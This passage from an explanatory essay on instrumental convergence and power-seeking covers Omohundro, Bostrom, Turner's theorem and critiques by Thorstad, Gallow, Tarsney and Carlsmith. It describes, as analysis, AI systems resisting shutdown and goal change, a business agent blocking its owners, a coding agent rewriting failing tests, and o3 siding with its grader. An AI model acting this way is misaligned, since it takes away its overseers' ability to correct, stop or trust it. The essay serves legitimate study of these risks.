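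An AI would also have a reason to keep its goal unchanged, though this is less obvious than its reason to survive. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal unchanged may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. A system might still accept a new goal in some cases. For example, one with very little money might let a marketer pay it to start promoting a product if the alternative were shutdown.

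### Four conditions

All of this is conditional. If a system has a final goal of a certain kind, then resources, continued operation and an unchanged goal are useful to it. Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples imply four conditions:

- The goal concerns the world, and not only the system's present output.
- It reaches past the current task.
- The system cannot satisfy it cheaply and then stop.
- The system acts on it by making plans that include itself, so it can work out what would happen if someone switched it off.

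Omohundro explains why designers might choose a goal that concerns the outside world. A chess robot might count its wins in an internal register. If its goal were to make that number as large as possible, it could skip the chess and raise the number directly. A goal of winning games avoids this problem, but it also gives the robot a reason to avoid being unplugged. Even the register goal would not be entirely safe, because if the goal were to keep the number high for years, the robot would have to protect the register.

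How long the goal lasts also matters. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that a robot sent to fetch coffee has "a strong incentive" to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a machine that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. Russell and Gallow can both be right. The robot has to last until it delivers the coffee, so it has a reason to stop anyone who is about to switch it off before then. If nobody is likely to, disabling the switch also wastes time, and after the delivery the robot has no further use for anything.

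A goal that sounds easy to satisfy may still give an agent reason to keep working. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them to check for mistakes. If it starts with a 1 per cent doubt and each count halves the doubt, ten counts leave about one chance in 100,000 of an error. An agent that maximises its probability of success will still count an eleventh time if it has no better option, and may gather resources for further tests. An agent that stops once it is 99.9 per cent sure will finish after four counts.

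Even when all four conditions hold, a system might not pursue what would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks writers on AI often argue that power would be useful to many agents and then assume that the agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe also requires that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

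### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They asked what optimal policies tend to have in common across different reward functions.

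In a simplified version of their example, an agent is in a corridor. One move switches it off for good, and the other takes it into a room with three places where it can stay indefinitely. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, it will head for whichever of the four final states (the three places and "off") has the highest reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If the room had 99 places, the optimal policy would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the assignments.

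The theorem applies to environments where, roughly, the final outcomes an agent can reach after one choice include a copy of those it can reach after another. Whatever the starting rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning them among the outcomes favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the other.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

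Here R(s) is the reward in the agent's present state s, and V*(s) is the most reward it can collect from now on, including R(s). The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. E averages over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

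The result depends on the agent looking ahead. If γ is 0, only the next step counts, and with random rewards the agent in the corridor is as likely to do better by switching off as by entering the room. The more powerful option is also not always the best one. In another example, one move leaves three destinations open and another leaves only two of them, but the first move is a detour for an agent that wants either of those two. The first move is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

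Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. A larger problem with drawing that conclusion is that training does not pick reward functions at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to rearrange the numbers so that they describe a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

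Thorstad also imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender who accepts this must also accept that developers could make AI harmless by offering it Dreamland. More plausibly, an agent would regard all those states as much the same, so we would learn little by counting them. An agent that wanted to run a business would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because it would have no customers in either. We can predict this from its goal without counting states.

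Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This argument assumes that the agent learns a goal. *The Veto Variable* also reports that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and it treats whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a cost as an open question.

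Philosophers have also studied the question without assuming that the agent maximises a sum of rewards. Gallow imagined a superintelligence with random desires and asked which choices they would favour. They favoured keeping the desires unchanged, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but did not generally favour survival or gathering resources. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, whether a fleet of ships or a chain of laboratories gives more power may depend on what the agent wants to do. Tarsney thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Few AI agents have such a chance now.

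### Four machines

The table applies the four conditions to a thermostat, AlphaZero, a coding agent that stops when its tests pass, and an agent told to keep a business profitable for years.

| | Concerns the world | Reaches past the task | Hard to satisfy | Plans include itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Loosely | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Often | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | No | Sometimes | Possibly |
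| Business agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat is safe because it does not plan, not because its goal is modest. It acts only on the current reading and does not work out what would happen to the room if someone cut the power, so it has no reason to prevent that. A system that plans ahead and has the final goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees for the next ten years would have a reason to secure the electricity supply, and perhaps to obstruct a landlord who wanted to renovate.

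AlphaZero does plan, but only over board positions, which include no plug or operator. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro on these grounds, and the objection, like Jebari and Lundborg's argument, is right about AlphaZero. Omohundro's robot, however, has the goal of playing chess in the real world and understands that people can unplug it. The objection also does not apply to agents built to plan actions on the internet or in a company's accounts.

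The coding agent's goal does concern the world, because its tests run on a real computer. While the tests are failing, it could have a reason to rewrite them or, if it knows it has a time limit, to extend the limit. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how far a model may go within a single assignment. But once the tests pass, shutdown would not interfere with the agent's goal, provided it really stops there. If it tried to make success as probable as possible, it might keep checking, like the agent with 32 paperclips.

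The business agent can meet all four conditions. Next year's profit depends on money, servers and a competent manager, so the agent has a reason to secure all of them and to stop the owners from replacing it with a worse manager. It won't necessarily want unlimited resources. Bostrom notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to expand or has equally able rivals, and a business that buys servers it doesn't need wastes money.

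But the instruction does not determine the agent's final goal. An agent whose goal is profit would treat an order to close the business as an obstacle, while an agent whose goal is to do whatever the owners currently want would treat it as a new task. The two agents might run the business identically for years, and the owners might not learn which one they had until they decided to retire and close the business.

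### Clean and messy goals

So far each agent has had one goal and a separate ability to pursue it. Carlsmith calls this kind of goal-directedness clean in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. A clean system has something like a slot for the goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a messy system, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and the system's goals are hard to separate from its skills and beliefs.

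In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah shows why the difference matters by comparing two tic-tac-toe players. One searches ahead for a win and the other looks up each position in a table, but they make the same moves. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Carlsmith thinks most minds fall between these extremes. People can plan a task they have never done before, but they may also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar.

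Training could push AI towards explicit planning if its tasks are varied, or towards rules of thumb if it must do familiar tasks quickly. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail when trading cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects that even AIs somewhat more capable than people will probably still be messy to some extent.

He also thinks that a messy system could seek power, citing as evidence that people do. Few dictators have had a single tidy goal. Suppose the business agent has several habits, such as keeping the website online, answering complaints and making sure there is enough money for next month. The habit of keeping the website online could lead the agent to block a shutdown even if it never calculated the effect on profit. It might also have a habit of obeying the owners, and which habit it followed could depend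 on how they worded the request. Resistance from a messy system is therefore harder to predict, but still possible.

A long deception is more difficult for a messy system. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. Bob will probably do the job worse, because he will be gentler with the animals and distressed by what he sees. A messy model that only pretended to share its developers' aims might likewise do worse work. It would also have to keep its good habits while they were useful and drop them when an opportunity came. Carlsmith sees some reason to think this takes cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpful work does. If so, messiness protects better against years of scheming than against an agent that refuses to stop.

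### Is the separation reassuring?

Because intelligence and goals are separable, capability alone is not enough to infer that an AI has purposes. AlphaZero's skill at chess did not give it any desire to stay plugged in. Anyone who argues that capable AI will pursue ends of its own therefore has to explain where those ends will come from. Gallow considers it fair to ask why a machine could not manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything, but he assumes that the machine has desires so that he can examine the rest of the argument.

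But a capable system that could lack goals may still end up with them. Companies want agents that can manage long projects, and reinforcement learning seems to have taught a version of o3 to side with its grader. Either commercial demand or training could give an AI a goal that intelligence alone would not.

If intelligence does not bring good goals with it, developers cannot expect their systems to become kinder as they become more capable. A business agent that overcharges careless clients may get better at overcharging them as it improves.

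Thorstad offers a more modest reassurance. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, which makes a disastrously literal reading of an instruction less likely. It is weaker evidence of what they will do when a worse action is rewarded. The late version of o3 presumably understood promises too, but whether it kept one depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Bostrom's thesis implies only that developers cannot rely on intelligence to give models good goals, and they may still succeed in doing so through training.

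Calling an AI "merely teleonomic" is not reassuring, because people could still have to deal with its attempts to avoid being switched off. A bacterium reaches oxygen without any idea of oxygen, and Russell's coffee robot would guard its off switch without any survival instinct. The business agent needs a plan that includes itself, which is more than a bacterium has, but it does not need to feel anything about the business or fear its own end. Some systems might not even need the plan. If training kept favouring versions that stayed in operation, a model could acquire a habit of avoiding shutdown, much as a bacterium swims away from poison.
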